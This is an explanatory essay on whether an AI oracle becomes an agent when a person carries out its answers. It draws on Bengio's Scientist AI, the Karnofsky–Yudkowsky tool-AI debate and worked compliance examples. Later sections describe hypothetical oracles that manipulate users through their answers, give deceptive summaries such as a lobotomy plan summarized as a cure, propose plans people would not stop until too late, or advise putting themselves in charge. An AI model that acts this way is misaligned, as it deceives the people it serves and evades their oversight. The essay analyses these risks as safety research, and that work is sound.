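# Whether an oracle whose answers a human carries out is effectively an agent

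## What oracles and agents are

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It can't send a payment, run a program or steer a machine. A person reads the answer and may or may not act on it. The design appeals to people who want help from a very capable AI without giving it any direct means of changing the world. But people tend to use the answers they ask for, and if someone reliably does whatever the oracle recommends, it's hard to say how much the restriction has achieved.

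A small real-life version of this happened in March 2023, as Mollman (2023) describes in *OpenAI GPT-4 users win followers by sharing how they’re using it*. The day after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, a designer named Jackson Greathouse Fall gave it a budget of $100 and the goal of turning that into as much money as possible, as fast as possible, without doing anything illegal. Fall would be its liaison to the physical world. "I will do everything you say," he wrote, and he promised to keep it up to date on the cash total. GPT-4 had him set up a website that would earn commissions on eco-friendly products, and it found a domain name, which Fall bought for less than $10.

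GPT-4 produced only text, and Fall did the buying. But to someone who saw only the cash balance and the website, the two together would have behaved much like one entrepreneur with one plan. Was there an agent here, in the sense that worries AI safety researchers? If so, was it GPT-4, Fall, or the two of them together?

### The five steps of an agent

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a standard agent five steps:

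1. **Observe.** It takes in information about the world.
2. **Model.** It uses that information to build a picture of how things stand and how they work.
3. **Forecast.** It works out what would probably follow from each thing it could do.
4. **Choose.** It picks the option whose forecast effects score best on its utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is.
5. **Carry out.** It does the thing it picked.

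An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, keeps track of their state, predicts the results of possible actions, chooses an action, and carries it out. Then it observes the results and repeats the process. A self-driving car is a reasonable example: it sees the road, keeps track of the other cars, predicts what will happen if it brakes or swerves, chooses to brake, and does so.

The last step needs an actuator, which turns a system's output into a change in the world. The actuator is a motor in the car, a program that places orders in an automated trading system, and Fall in Fall's experiment. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) cite in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through "effectors", another name for actuators.

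Step 4 also needs a selection criterion, the standard by which a system gives one answer rather than another, such as accuracy, the user's approval, or a later outcome like profit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, has no preference about how things turn out if it is trained only to match its probabilities to the data, but giving one category twice the weight of the other creates a preference. A user may not be able to tell which criterion an oracle uses, because two oracles can give the same answer to the same question, one because the answer is true and the other because people like hearing it.

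A plain predicting oracle lacks steps 4 and 5. It may well do step 3, since people can ask it what effects something would have, but it doesn't choose its answer for the effects the answer will have. A planning oracle, whose answers are recommended courses of action, is the harder case.

| Step | Agent | Planning oracle | Oracle that only predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
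| 2. Model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Forecast | Effects of its own options | Effects of plans, if people carry them out | Only if the question is about effects |
| 4. Choose | By those effects | By those effects, taking it for granted that people obey | No: accuracy settles the answer |
| 5. Carry out | Yes | No | No |

In Arbital's account, a planning oracle at step 4 looks for the plan that would do the most good, assuming people carry it out. It doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so or try to make that likelier. In symbols, an ordinary agent picks the output π with the highest E[U | do(π)], the expected value of the outcome, U, given that the system outputs π. A planning oracle picks the π with the highest E[U | do(π), people obey].

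That extra condition can change which plan is recommended. Suppose a plan saves lives only if someone follows it. Plan A would save 1,000 lives but sounds so strange that there's only a 5% chance of anyone following it, while plan B would save 300 and has a 90% chance. A planning oracle compares 1,000 with 300 and recommends A. An agent that can act only by printing text compares the expected numbers of lives saved, 50 and 270, and recommends B. Or it looks for a more persuasive way to present plan A, which becomes the better choice once compliance (the probability that a person carries out the answer they got) passes 27%. A planning oracle that works as intended has no such reason to persuade anyone.

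Restricting an AI to a text channel doesn't by itself make it a planning oracle, though. One of Arbital's hypothetical failures is an AI that can output only text but still chooses whatever output it expects to have the best effects. The text is then its "motor channel", and the people reading it are part of the environment it optimizes.

### Tools, genies and sovereigns

In this literature, a tool is a system that turns an input into an output without pursuing a goal or having any preference about what happens next. A pocket calculator is a tool, and it is also a very narrow, superhuman oracle. The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, by way of *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. Bostrom allows that an oracle might be a tool like this or a rational agent that can act only by answering. He seems to have doubted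 that a tool-like oracle would stay tool-like as it got stronger. *Superintelligence 16*, the next guide in the series, interprets him as arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal already.

Bostrom also compared oracles with two more ambitious designs, genies and sovereigns. In *Superintelligence*, a genie carries out a high-level command, then "pauses to await the next command". A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world towards broad and possibly very long-range aims. He thought the difference between genies and sovereigns was small, and that any of the three systems could more or less imitate the others. He also remarked that if you're going to lock a genie up physically, you may be better off asking it for blueprints, like those Fall was working from one page at a time, instead of actions.

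### Being an agent and running alone

Agency and autonomy are different properties. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out (they use "intention" loosely, so that it can apply to software), and autonomy as the extent to which a system's designers mean it to operate without the user's involvement. Autonomy is largely a design decision, since the developers of a very capable agent can still make it stop and ask before every step. People often object that a system like GPT-4 in Fall's experiment can't be an agent because it acts only when someone prompts it. It does need prompting, but that is a fact about its autonomy and doesn't rule out agency.

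A system can have autonomy without agency, or agency with little autonomy. *Superintelligence 15* describes a hypothetical AI that reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books. It is autonomous because it works without human prompting, but it isn't an agent because it isn't trying to bring anything about, not even the more efficient production of science books. Feng and colleagues describe an agent with many tools that deliberately returns to the user for feedback so that it can choose its next actions well. It has a goal and the means to pursue it, but it has little autonomy because it spends much of its time waiting for the user.

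Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* uses the term "autonomous AGI" for the far end of the autonomy scale, a system that its makers intend neither to need nor to accept further direction. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth or more.) GPT-4 with Fall was close to the other end, since the business would have stopped if Fall had gone on holiday. But the agent in the second example also stops when its user goes on holiday, so being able to continue without the user can't be what makes something an agent.

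### Stricter and looser definitions

The five-step loop is one of many definitions of an agent, and none is generally accepted. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". GPT-4, as Fall used it, seems to meet neither definition, because it had no independence and no tools.

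*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) gives a stricter account, setting three conditions for what it calls functional agency. The system must use information from its environment to generate actions towards an objective. It must have an outcome model, which represents how actions lead to results. It must also adapt its behavior to maintain its performance when the relationship between actions and results changes. A system that only chooses the means to a goal someone else has supplied can still meet these conditions.

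These conditions come in degrees. A thermostat reacts to the temperature but has no outcome model and can't adapt, so it doesn't count. A human being scores at the top on all three. Miehling and colleagues put a language model in between: it adapts to what is in the conversation, but its outcome model consists of correlations between prompts and responses, where a self-driving car has a model of what its own steering and braking will do. (That was a 2025 grade for a bare language model, without tools.)

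*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) starts from an oracle that always draws its reply to a given question from the same distribution of possible replies. The oracle becomes "agentic" if it has either of two further capabilities: goal-directed control of its own work, such as breaking a task into parts and revising its plan, or access, even read-only, to an environment of files, databases or web pages. This bar is low, partly because Wang's purpose is to work out what such systems cost to run, not whether they are dangerous.

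A second amateur experiment shows how much the choice matters. Over the second half of 2025, Nathan Smith let ChatGPT pick the stocks for a real $100 portfolio. Futurism reported that he gave it trading data every day. Once a week it could also use Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT does its own extended web search before it answers, according to Smith's *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?* (2026, posted as nathanbsmith729). The account rose by about 25% in the first month but was 11% below its starting value by Thanksgiving, according to HackerNoon's *Can ChatGPT Outperform the Market?*, an earlier post in the same series.

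Roughly speaking, ChatGPT was an ordinary oracle by Wang's definition on the days when Smith typed in all the data, and an agentic oracle on the day when it looked for data itself. The classification is the same whether Smith acted on the answers or threw them away.

Under the IBM definition, the weekly web search doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is an agent, so a different test is needed. Suppose Smith had told ChatGPT that he would buy whatever it told him to sall and sell whatever it told him to buy. A system with functional agency and the goal of growing the account would reverse its advice, while a system that only reports which shares look promising would give the same advice as before. So here too, Smith's obedience doesn't make ChatGPT an agent, but how ChatGPT responds to facts about his obedience is good evidence of whether it is one.

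Under some definitions, an oracle might count as an agent because a human carries out its answers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts a model, due to Bommarito and colleagues, in which minimal agency requires a goal, perception, and action, where action means the ability to affect the environment. An oracle that everyone ignores lacks this ability, but it arguably gains it, with no change to its code, once someone reliably does what it says. Whether it does depends on whether an effect that passes through another person's decision counts as the oracle's own, which the definition doesn't specify.

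### Why the question matters for AI safety

The distinction between oracles and agents matters because at least one safety plan depends on it. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a powerful system that predicts and explains but does not act. They argued in 2025 that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (means of acting on the world) to pose the dangers they have in mind. Removing any one of the three should prevent most ways of losing control. They try to remove goals altogether and to limit affordances to giving probabilities.

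*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer version of the case, which rests on a distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that predicts in order to influence events. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Any agency a user needs goes into a scaffold, a separate layer of software that people can inspect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the installation goes ahead only if the estimates stay within preset safety limits.

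Both papers admit that the predictor could end up as part of an agent anyway. The 2025 paper grants that even a question-answering oracle may count as an agent that interacts with its environment indirectly, through its users. It also describes how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps unintentionally, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. Fall did nearly the same thing with GPT-4, but he did by hand what the paper has a program do. The 2026 guarantees cover harmful goals that arise inside the predictor, but not the safety of any agent that someone builds around it. The designers also can't count on users to ignore the answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) observes that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to inform them, and therefore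 to influence them.

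## The argument that a person who follows the answers completes an agent

### Where the argument comes from

If a planning oracle lacks only the last step of the agent loop, a person who carries out its answers seems to supply that step. This idea dates back to at least August 2008, when the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Dreams of Friendliness*, a blog post criticizing the proposal to build a superintelligence that only answers questions. A reader, Tim Tyler, commented, "An Oracle has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice."

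Tyler was arguing that oracles are weak, though, not that they are dangerous. The weaker an AI's actuators are, Tyler said, the less it can do for you, and advice is a weak actuator because a human has to act on every piece of it, slowly. Tyler expected people who relied on such a system to be overrun by somebody else's army of robots. On this view an oracle is an agent with poor equipment. People now sometimes turn this into a much stronger claim, that an oracle is either useless because nobody acts on its answers or as much of an agent as any other system because somebody does.

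Another commenter, Shane, proposed a more passive machine in the same thread. It would take in information, build one huge probability distribution from it, and halt. People could then consult the distribution when making decisions. Shane compared the machine to a very fancy version of GZIP, a program that compresses files. He accepted that it "would be dangerous once you put people into the equation", but saw no danger in the machine itself. Yudkowsky doubted that a superintelligence could be so passive, because answering a question about what a hostile AI would do might lead it to run one inside its own model of the world.

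Yudkowsky also edited *Advanced nonagent*, the Arbital entry with the five-step loop; the entry's current version dates from June 2016. Its example of a text-only AI, for which the text is a "motor channel", supports a different point from Tyler's. Yudkowsky describes that AI as "an agent that somebody is trying to use as part of a larger process". It is an agent because of how it picks its output, and it would still be one, though unsuccessful, if everyone ignored it.

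Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, likewise treated an oracle as an agent from the start, one whose designers let it do nothing but answer questions. They expected most oracles to have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of the answers. Bengio and colleagues cite that paper when they concede that an oracle may count as an agent that works through its users.

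However, they conclude only that this indirect influence would be worrying if the AI had goals in the real world. An AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions would have such a goal, since it could be right more often by making the world more predictable. They therefore concede the uncontroversial point that an oracle can affect the world, but leave open whether it has any reason to.

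### Four premises and three conclusions

Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An agent is a system that chooses its outputs by their modeled effects, and whose outputs then take effect.
2. It makes no difference what carries an output into effect.
3. A person who reliably follows an oracle's answers carries its outputs into effect.
4. The oracle chooses its answers by their modeled effects.

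Therefore an oracle with a reliable follower is an agent.

"Modeled effects" are the effects that the system itself forecasts. Premise 1 condenses the five-step loop. Its first half covers observing, modeling, forecasting and choosing, and its second half covers carrying out the choice.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) has a useful pair of words for what the other premises contribute. In the standard question-answering set-up, a system has the ability to influence the world, through its answers, and also an incentive to, because it earns its reward by being right and a self-fulfilling prophecy is a way of being right. Premises 2 and 3 are about ability. Premise 4 is closer to incentive, and it's true of some oracles and false of others, depending on how their makers trained them and what people ask. (Bengio and colleagues allow that even their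 own design might take on a degree of agency if someone asked it for plans of action.)

The conclusion is vaguer than the premises, and people mean at least three things by it. The pair claim is that the oracle and the person who follows it together form an agent. In the case of Jackson Greathouse Fall and the $100 business, GPT-4 and Fall would jointly be an entrepreneur. The component claim is that the oracle itself becomes an agent when a person follows it, so GPT-4 would have become one when Fall began doing as it said. The equivalence claim goes further, holding that a followed oracle is as much an agent, and as dangerous, as a system that acts by itself. GPT-4 with Fall would then be equivalent in both respects to a GPT-4 that had its own web browser and bank account.

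The pair claim depends on the fewest assumptions. Something in the pair has to make choices based on their effects, but that could be the person, so the claim can be true even if premise 4 is false. Shane seems to have held a similar view about the passive machine while rejecting the component claim.

The component claim does need premise 4, but it is odd to say that an oracle becomes an agent when someone follows its answers. How an oracle selects its answers is a fact about the oracle, and it is settled by the time an answer appears. The follower adds only the second half of premise 1, that the outputs take effect. If being an agent requires that half, an oracle stops being an agent whenever no one is carrying out its answers. If it doesn't, as Yudkowsky's text-only example suggests, the oracle was already an agent without the follower.

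The equivalence claim needs all four premises, and premise 2 would have to hold for danger as well as for agency. Tyler's comment is evidence that someone can accept the rest of the argument and still reject this extension to danger. An advice-giver that works through slow humans may be an agent but much less able to do harm.

Premise 2 is pretty plausible as a claim about agency only. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Aja Huang, one of its developers at Google DeepMind, placed the stones where the program indicated. Nobody thinks that Huang beat Lee, and replacing him with a robot arm would have changed nothing about the games.

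A critic could answer that people, unlike robot arms, get tired, misread instructions, and refuse. Huang would presumably have stopped if the screen had shown an instruction to tip the board over. These differences affect how much the system gets done and what it can do without being stopped, but not whether it is an agent. A self-driving car with sluggish brakes is still an agent. The best defense of premise 2 is therefore to accept the differences and count them against the equivalence claim rather than against the premise.

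### What obedience does to the joint policy

A little probability makes premises 2 and 3 more exact. A policy is a rule for going from a situation to an action, possibly with some randomness in it. Write q for the question, o for the oracle's answer, and a for what the person then does. Let π(o|q) be the probability that the oracle gives answer o to question q. Let H(a|o) be the probability that a person who reads answer o does a. The policy of the two together is then

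P(a|q) = Σₒ π(o|q) H(a|o)

The probability that the person takes an action is a sum over every answer the oracle might give. Each term is the probability of that answer multiplied by the probability that it leads the person to take the action. Suppose the oracle is asked whether to turn on the heating and answers "heat" with probability 0.9. The person obeys that answer 80% of the time and never turns the heating on after any other answer. The probability that the heating goes on is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

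Now make the person perfectly obedient. H(a|o) is 1 if a is the action that the answer recommends, and 0 for any other action. Every term in the sum disappears except the one for that answer, which leaves

P(a|q) = π(a|q)

A person who simply carries out the oracle's answers does not affect which actions are taken. Someone who could see only the questions and the actions could not tell whether a human came between them.

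Real people are somewhere in between. Say a person follows the answer with probability c (this is compliance) and otherwise does whatever they would have done anyway, which we can write as D(a). Then

P(a|q) = c π(a|q) + (1 − c) D(a)

and for any action the joint policy differs from the oracle's own policy by at most 1 − c. In the heating example c is 0.8, and the gap is 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18, just inside the limit of 0.20. At 99% compliance the gap can't exceed one percentage point. So there's no threshold at which a person turns from a free decision-maker into an actuator. The joint policy just slides towards the oracle's as c rises.

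At the other end, where c is 0, the oracle has no influence. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes burying the computers in a dozen meters of concrete and never letting anyone near them. It says this would be safe, but you'd get nothing out of the AI.

People who favor oracles hope that AIs can do only informational work, with humans approving and carrying out every action, and that the results will be just as superintelligent without the risk. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes this hope and argues against it. The formula shows why it's hard to get both the results and the safety. The results match those of the oracle's own policy only as c approaches 1, and then the mistakes match too. A person who obeys good and bad answers at the same rate reduces benefit and harm in the same proportion.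 To do better, the person has to disobey bad answers more often than good ones, which requires being able to recognize them.

The essay doesn't support the equivalence claim either. It argues that AIs restricted to supporting humans will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than ones that act and learn for themselves. If that's right, a person and an oracle together make a worse agent than one the same developers could have built without the person.

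A planning oracle assumes that people will carry out its plans. Full compliance makes that assumption true, so the oracle ranks plans just as an ordinary agent would. In the earlier example of the two life-saving plans, both systems would recommend plan A. The less the user resists, the less it matters which kind of system gives the advice, although a fully obedient user also leaves the agent with no reason to be persuasive.

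The formula leaves out any information the person has besides the answer, such as what they can see for themselves, and this may lead them to act quite differently. It also covers only the questions people ask, whereas a system that acts by itself will respond to situations nobody thought to ask about.

How close people come to c = 1 in practice is an empirical question. People are willing to ask an AI for answers. In a preregistered experiment, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that participants relied on an AI as an oracle for subjective personal questions more than they relied on someone they believed was human. But willingness to ask doesn't establish compliance, since people can ask for an answer and then ignore it.

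### Heating a room by asking

The formula covers one question and one action. Agents usually act repeatedly and check their progress in between, so a useful case to examine is a person who keeps returning with the same question.

For example, a person might want to keep the room they are in at 20 °C with a manual heater. The room warms by 1 °C every half hour the heater is on and cools by 0.5 °C every half hour it is off. Every half hour, the person tells an oracle the temperature and asks whether to heat the room for the next half hour. The oracle answers "on" if the room is below 20 °C and "off" otherwise, and the person does as it says.

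If the room starts at 20 °C, the answer is "off", and half an hour later it's at 19.5 °C. Now the answer is "on", and the room warms to 20.5 °C. Two "off" answers bring it back down to 20 °C and then 19.5 °C, and the cycle repeats, with the heating on for one half hour in every three. The room stays between 19.5 °C and 20.5 °C all day. (A room that started at 19.9 °C would peak at 20.9 °C, so the band depends a little on the starting point.)

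Suppose the person is on the phone at 8:30 and doesn't carry out the answer "on". The room falls to 19 °C instead of rising to 20.5 °C. At 9:00 they ask again, and the oracle answers "on" because 19 °C is below 20 °C. By 9:30 the room is at exactly the temperature it would have had without the mistake, even if nobody told the oracle about it.

A person could instead ask only once, in the morning, and get a plan for the whole day: off, on, off, off, on, off, and so on. If they follow every step, the result is the same as with the half-hourly questions. If they miss one "on", the room loses half a degree when it should have gained one, and nothing in the plan corrects for that, so the room stays 1.5 °C colder than it should be.

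| Time | No mistakes | Asks every half hour, misses 8:30 | Follows a morning plan, misses 8:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 20.0 °C, off | 20.0 °C, off | 20.0 °C, off |
| 8:30 | 19.5 °C, on | 19.5 °C, on (missed) | 19.5 °C, on (missed) |
| 9:00 | 20.5 °C, off | 19.0 °C, on | 19.0 °C, off |
| 9:30 | 20.0 °C, off | 20.0 °C, off | 18.5 °C, off |
| 10:00 | 19.5 °C, on | 19.5 °C, on | 18.0 °C, on |
| 10:30 | 20.5 °C, off | 20.5 °C, off | 19.0 °C, off |
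| 11:00 | 20.0 °C, off | 20.0 °C, off | 18.5 °C, off |

The difference is like that between printed driving directions, which are useless after one wrong turn, and a satnav, which works out a new route from wherever the driver is.

This matters for premise 3 because "reliably" means something different in the two cases. A person who follows each instruction with 95% probability will complete a 20-step plan without a slip only about 36% of the time. The same person asking 20 separate questions will slip about once, and the next answer will correct for it. Repeated consultation therefore gives an agent-like result even with a fairly careless human, while a single plan needs a very careful one. An agent in the five-step sense is also supposed to observe the results of its actions and repeat the cycle, which the half-hourly questions make possible and the morning plan doesn't.

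The oracle can do all this without memory. Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to start afresh with every query, so that identical queries get the same result and no goals or self-knowledge can build up between queries. They worry that a hidden agent could still infer its own situation from details in the question, and one of their safeguards is to leave out any mention of the AI. That safeguard would have nothing to remove in the heated room. The temperature already reflects whatever happened in the last half hour, and the person reports it without meaning to convey anything else.

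In Wang's account of agentic oracles, an oracle with access to an environment can inspect its state, take an action, check the outcome and repeat. Wang describes this process using states, observations, available actions, a score and a rule for how actions change the state. In the heated room, the state is the temperature, the observation is the reading, the actions are the two settings, the score is the distance from 20 °C, and the rule is given by the gains and losses per half hour. But the person does the inspecting and acting, and the oracle has access only to the question.

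Instead of asking whether to heat, the person could ask, "Is it below 20 °C?" and turn the heating on if the answer is yes and off if it's no. The temperatures would be the same as before, and so would the recovery after a missed "on". But the answerer would only be reporting a fact, which a cheap thermometer could do just as well.

The person used to copy the oracle's answer, and now they translate it. The answer "on" has become "yes", and the step from "yes" to turning on the heating has moved into H. The product of π and H hasn't changed. In general, you can't work out the two factors from their product, so watching what a person and an oracle do together won't show you which one is choosing. Likewise, if AlphaGo had only estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and Huang had always played the move with the highest estimate, Lee Sedol would have faced the same moves.

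The thermometer case is a problem for the component claim, because the behavior that made the oracle look like an agent is still there when a thermometer gives the answers, and nobody wants to say the thermometer has become an agent. The case does not undermine the pair claim. The person and the thermometer together keep the room near 20 °C, and they do it on purpose, because the person has a goal and knows what heating does.

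Even the oracle's answers to the original question, whether to heat, don't prove that it chooses by effects. It might follow a rule of answering "on" below 20 °C, or it might forecast the temperature with and without heating and pick whichever comes closer to 20 °C. In this room both methods always give the same answer. They give different answers if someone installs a stronger heater, one that adds 2 °C per half hour, and tells the oracle. At 19.5 °C the oracle with the simple rule still answers "on", which would take the room to 21.5 °C. The forecasting oracle answers "off", because without heating the room would fall to 19 °C, which is closer to 20 °C. Only the forecasting oracle satisfies premise 4, and neither the person nor anyone watching could have known which one they had until the heater changed.

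### Thermometers, road signs and encyclopedias

An obvious objection is that the argument proves too much. Drivers obey stop signs at least as reliably as Fall obeyed GPT-4, parents keep a child home from school because of a thermometer reading, and people have for generations acted on what they read in encyclopedias. If a faithful follower is enough to complete an agent, then stop signs, thermometers and encyclopedias are agents, and the word "agent" does not help in deciding which AI systems to worry about.

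The best reply is that these things fail the first half of premise 1. A thermometer's reading depends on the child's temperature, not on what the parents will do about it. If doctors announced that 39 °C was a sign of good health, and every parent believed them, thermometers would still show 39 °C for the same children. Similarly, an encyclopedia article on mushrooms stays the same whatever its reader plans to do with the information.

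Road signs are a little different, because somebody chose them for their effects. The highway authority put the stop sign at the junction because it expected drivers to stop. The authority did the forecasting and the choosing, and the sign helps carry out its decision, so if there is an agent here besides the drivers, it is the authority.

Some signs are less simple, such as the electronic signs that display variable speed limits on many motorways. Software could forecast the traffic under each possible limit and display the one that should cause the least congestion. That software would choose its output by modeled effects, and the drivers would carry it out, so the argument does classify the software as an agent. This seems no more absurd than calling a self-driving car an agent. The software is a very narrow agent, and it would still be one if the motorway authority replaced the drivers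 with automatic cars that received the limit by radio. So where the argument does apply to everyday equipment, most people could accept its conclusion.

The reply saves the argument only by narrowing it, because it makes agency depend on how the system chooses its outputs. If a thermometer isn't an agent because its readings don't depend on what people will do with them, then an oracle whose answers don't depend on what people will do with them isn't an agent either, even if everyone does what it says. This rules out the broader claim that acting on a system's advice in any way makes it an agent. The remaining component claim is that an oracle that already chooses its answers by their effects can count as an agent when people follow it.

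The objection makes the pair claim less interesting without refuting it. A person with an encyclopedia does form something that observes, forecasts, chooses and acts, but a person without one does all of that too. The pair claim is informative about oracles only if the pair does something that the person wouldn't have done alone. The person with the thermometer hardly meets this condition, while Fall with GPT-4 arguably does, since the plan for the business came from GPT-4.

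### An oracle never starts anything

Another objection is that premise 1 leaves out initiative, which is essential. An oracle waits for a question, answers it, and stops. It never decides on its own to do something about the heating. Bengio and colleagues stress this about their own design, which responds to queries and keeps no running record of what is happening in the world. The story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* opens with a builder who is reassured by a similar thought, that the system can't do unlimited harm because it is just a text predictor with certain mental faculties deliberately left out.

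Part of the reply is that an oracle lacks autonomy if it waits to be asked. But a lack of autonomy doesn't rule out agency, as with GPT-4 and Fall. Even Wang's agentic oracle can take its goal from the query, and it needs a query to start, though it may decide for itself when to stop.

A stronger reply is that initiative is very easy to add. In the heated room, the person supplies it by asking the same question every half hour. An alarm clock could remind them to ask, or a short program could send the question automatically, and the answers and the room's temperature would stay the same. If initiative separated agents from non-agents, adding an alarm clock could turn a non-agent into an agent, which is hard to believe.

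One question can also be enough to produce an agent. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined someone asking an oracle how to harvest grain more efficiently. The oracle says to build a robot, and asks the user to wait thirty seconds for the specifications and the software. Once the user has built the robot and run the code, the robot works in the fields without anyone asking further questions. The oracle hasn't started anything on its own, but it has written a program that can. The commenter noted that you could forbid all questions that involve computers or code, but the oracle could then tell you about less and less of the world. The commenter also worried that the correct answer to many questions of the form "How can I do this most efficiently?" might be "Put me in charge of it."

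So a followed oracle may still be an agent even though it lacks initiative. The lack of initiative is a better objection to the equivalence claim. A system that acts by itself can respond to something that no human has noticed, and an oracle can't. An oracle's influence also depends on how often someone consults it. In the heated room, if the person asks every four hours instead of every half hour, and leaves the heating as it is in between, the room cools from 20 °C to 16 °C before the next "on" and then heats up to 24 °C before the next "off". The temperature band is then 8 °C wide instead of 1 °C, although the oracle, its rule and the person's obedience haven't changed.

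## Whether giving an answer is an action

In the heated room, the word "on" stood in for turning on a heater. The argument likewise treats every answer as an action by the oracle. Many people who favor oracles disagree. They think an oracle works something out and states the result, and that stating a result isn't acting, however faithfully somebody follows it. If they're right, premise 4 is false, because an oracle may forecast the effects of a plan but doesn't choose its answers for the effects those answers will have.

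### Reporting and executing

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave this reply in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organization. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which compares several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings and get another.

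Karnofsky described a "tool" and an agent as two programs that both start by calculating which action, A, would maximize some parameter P, given a set of data D. The agent then executes A. The tool instead summarizes the calculation for the user: what A is, what intermediate results it would probably have, and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky's tool is a planning oracle, and Yudkowsky called it one in his reply.

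One of the tool's steps works out which action would maximize P, and the other reports the result. Neither instructs the tool to maximize P, so Karnofsky thought it was a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something, and he saw no reason to expect its summaries to be deceptive. It could still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an error rather than an attempt to deceive. He noted that even Watson, the computer that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, can display its top candidate answers with a score beside each.

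This reply shows that premise 4 is ambiguous. An oracle that "chooses its answers by their modeled effects" could be comparing the effects of the plans that the answers describe, or the effects of giving the answers. Google Maps compares the journey times of routes, not the effects of displaying them, so a driver who is scared of motorways but hasn't changed the settings will still get the motorway route whenever it is fastest.

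Karnofsky thought programmers could usually build a tool that scores possible actions without executing them. It seemed to him, though he wasn't highly confident, that intelligence involves listing and scoring actions before executing any, so a programmer could leave out the instructions for executing them. Some people had objected that the tool would need to collect data to score its options, and that collecting data is already acting. He answered that the tool would use only the data it already had. If more data would help, it could report this to the user, with instructions for getting the data.

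### What "report" leaves out

Yudkowsky answered later in 2012, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a few lines of code that went through every possible action, predicted and scored its outcome, and kept track of the best action so far. The last line reported the best action found. Yudkowsky objected that reporting it involved far more than the code suggested.

Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue tells you to move a pawn, and you ask why. The full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, which nobody can read. The program therefore needs some standard for picking a short explanation from a vast number of possible ones. Yudkowsky described how this might work. The program would model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the world after each explanation, and select an explanation on that basis. These are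 steps 2, 3 and 4 of the agent loop, and the program is acting on the user's mind.

The effect of an oracle's answers then depends a lot on the standard it uses to choose them. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle says that they will die soon whatever they do. The person despairs and ends their life, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky used this to show what might go wrong if the oracle aims for accuracy. He added that if it aims for good outcomes instead, it might say something false because believing it would lead the user to what the oracle counts as a good outcome. If it aims for happy users, it has a reason to talk them into taking drugs.

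Stuart Armstrong made a similar criticism in *Tools versus agents*, arguing that the criteria for a good summary take over the role of an agent's utility function. If the criterion is that people in the future would agree that the summary was good, a plan to lobotomize everyone, summarized as a plan to cure everyone, could rank first, since nobody would be able to disagree.

Yudkowsky and Armstrong show that reporting involves choosing, but not that an oracle has to choose its answers by their effects. Google Maps draws a line along the route by a fixed rule, and the line is the same whether or not the driver will believe it. An oracle could similarly give the shortest explanation that contains no false statement, without modeling the reader. Its explanations might be hard to follow, or impossible for a human to verify, and users would presumably ask for better ones. The danger is that developers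 would then improve them by selecting explanations for their effect on readers.

One of Armstrong's arguments assumes that this has already happened. He imagined a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start carrying it out, but he argued that a tool couldn't propose it. People would get suspicious after the second murder and stop, so the plan wouldn't achieve anything. The tool would therefore propose only plans that people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late, which means it would be searching for seductive plans.

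But this follows only if the tool takes account of people stopping. One commenter objected that a tool only tries to report correctly which plans score highest on P, not to produce output that maximizes P. Another replied that the consequences of producing a plan begin to matter if P includes how the operators will respond to seeing it. The second commenter stated the disagreement more exactly than Karnofsky or Armstrong did.

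### The exchange on LessWrong

The dispute came up again in 2025, when a post on the online forum LessWrong announced the Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues. A commenter made the followed-oracle argument that if you plan to do the experiments the system suggests, or "act on any advice it gives in any way, then it's an agent."

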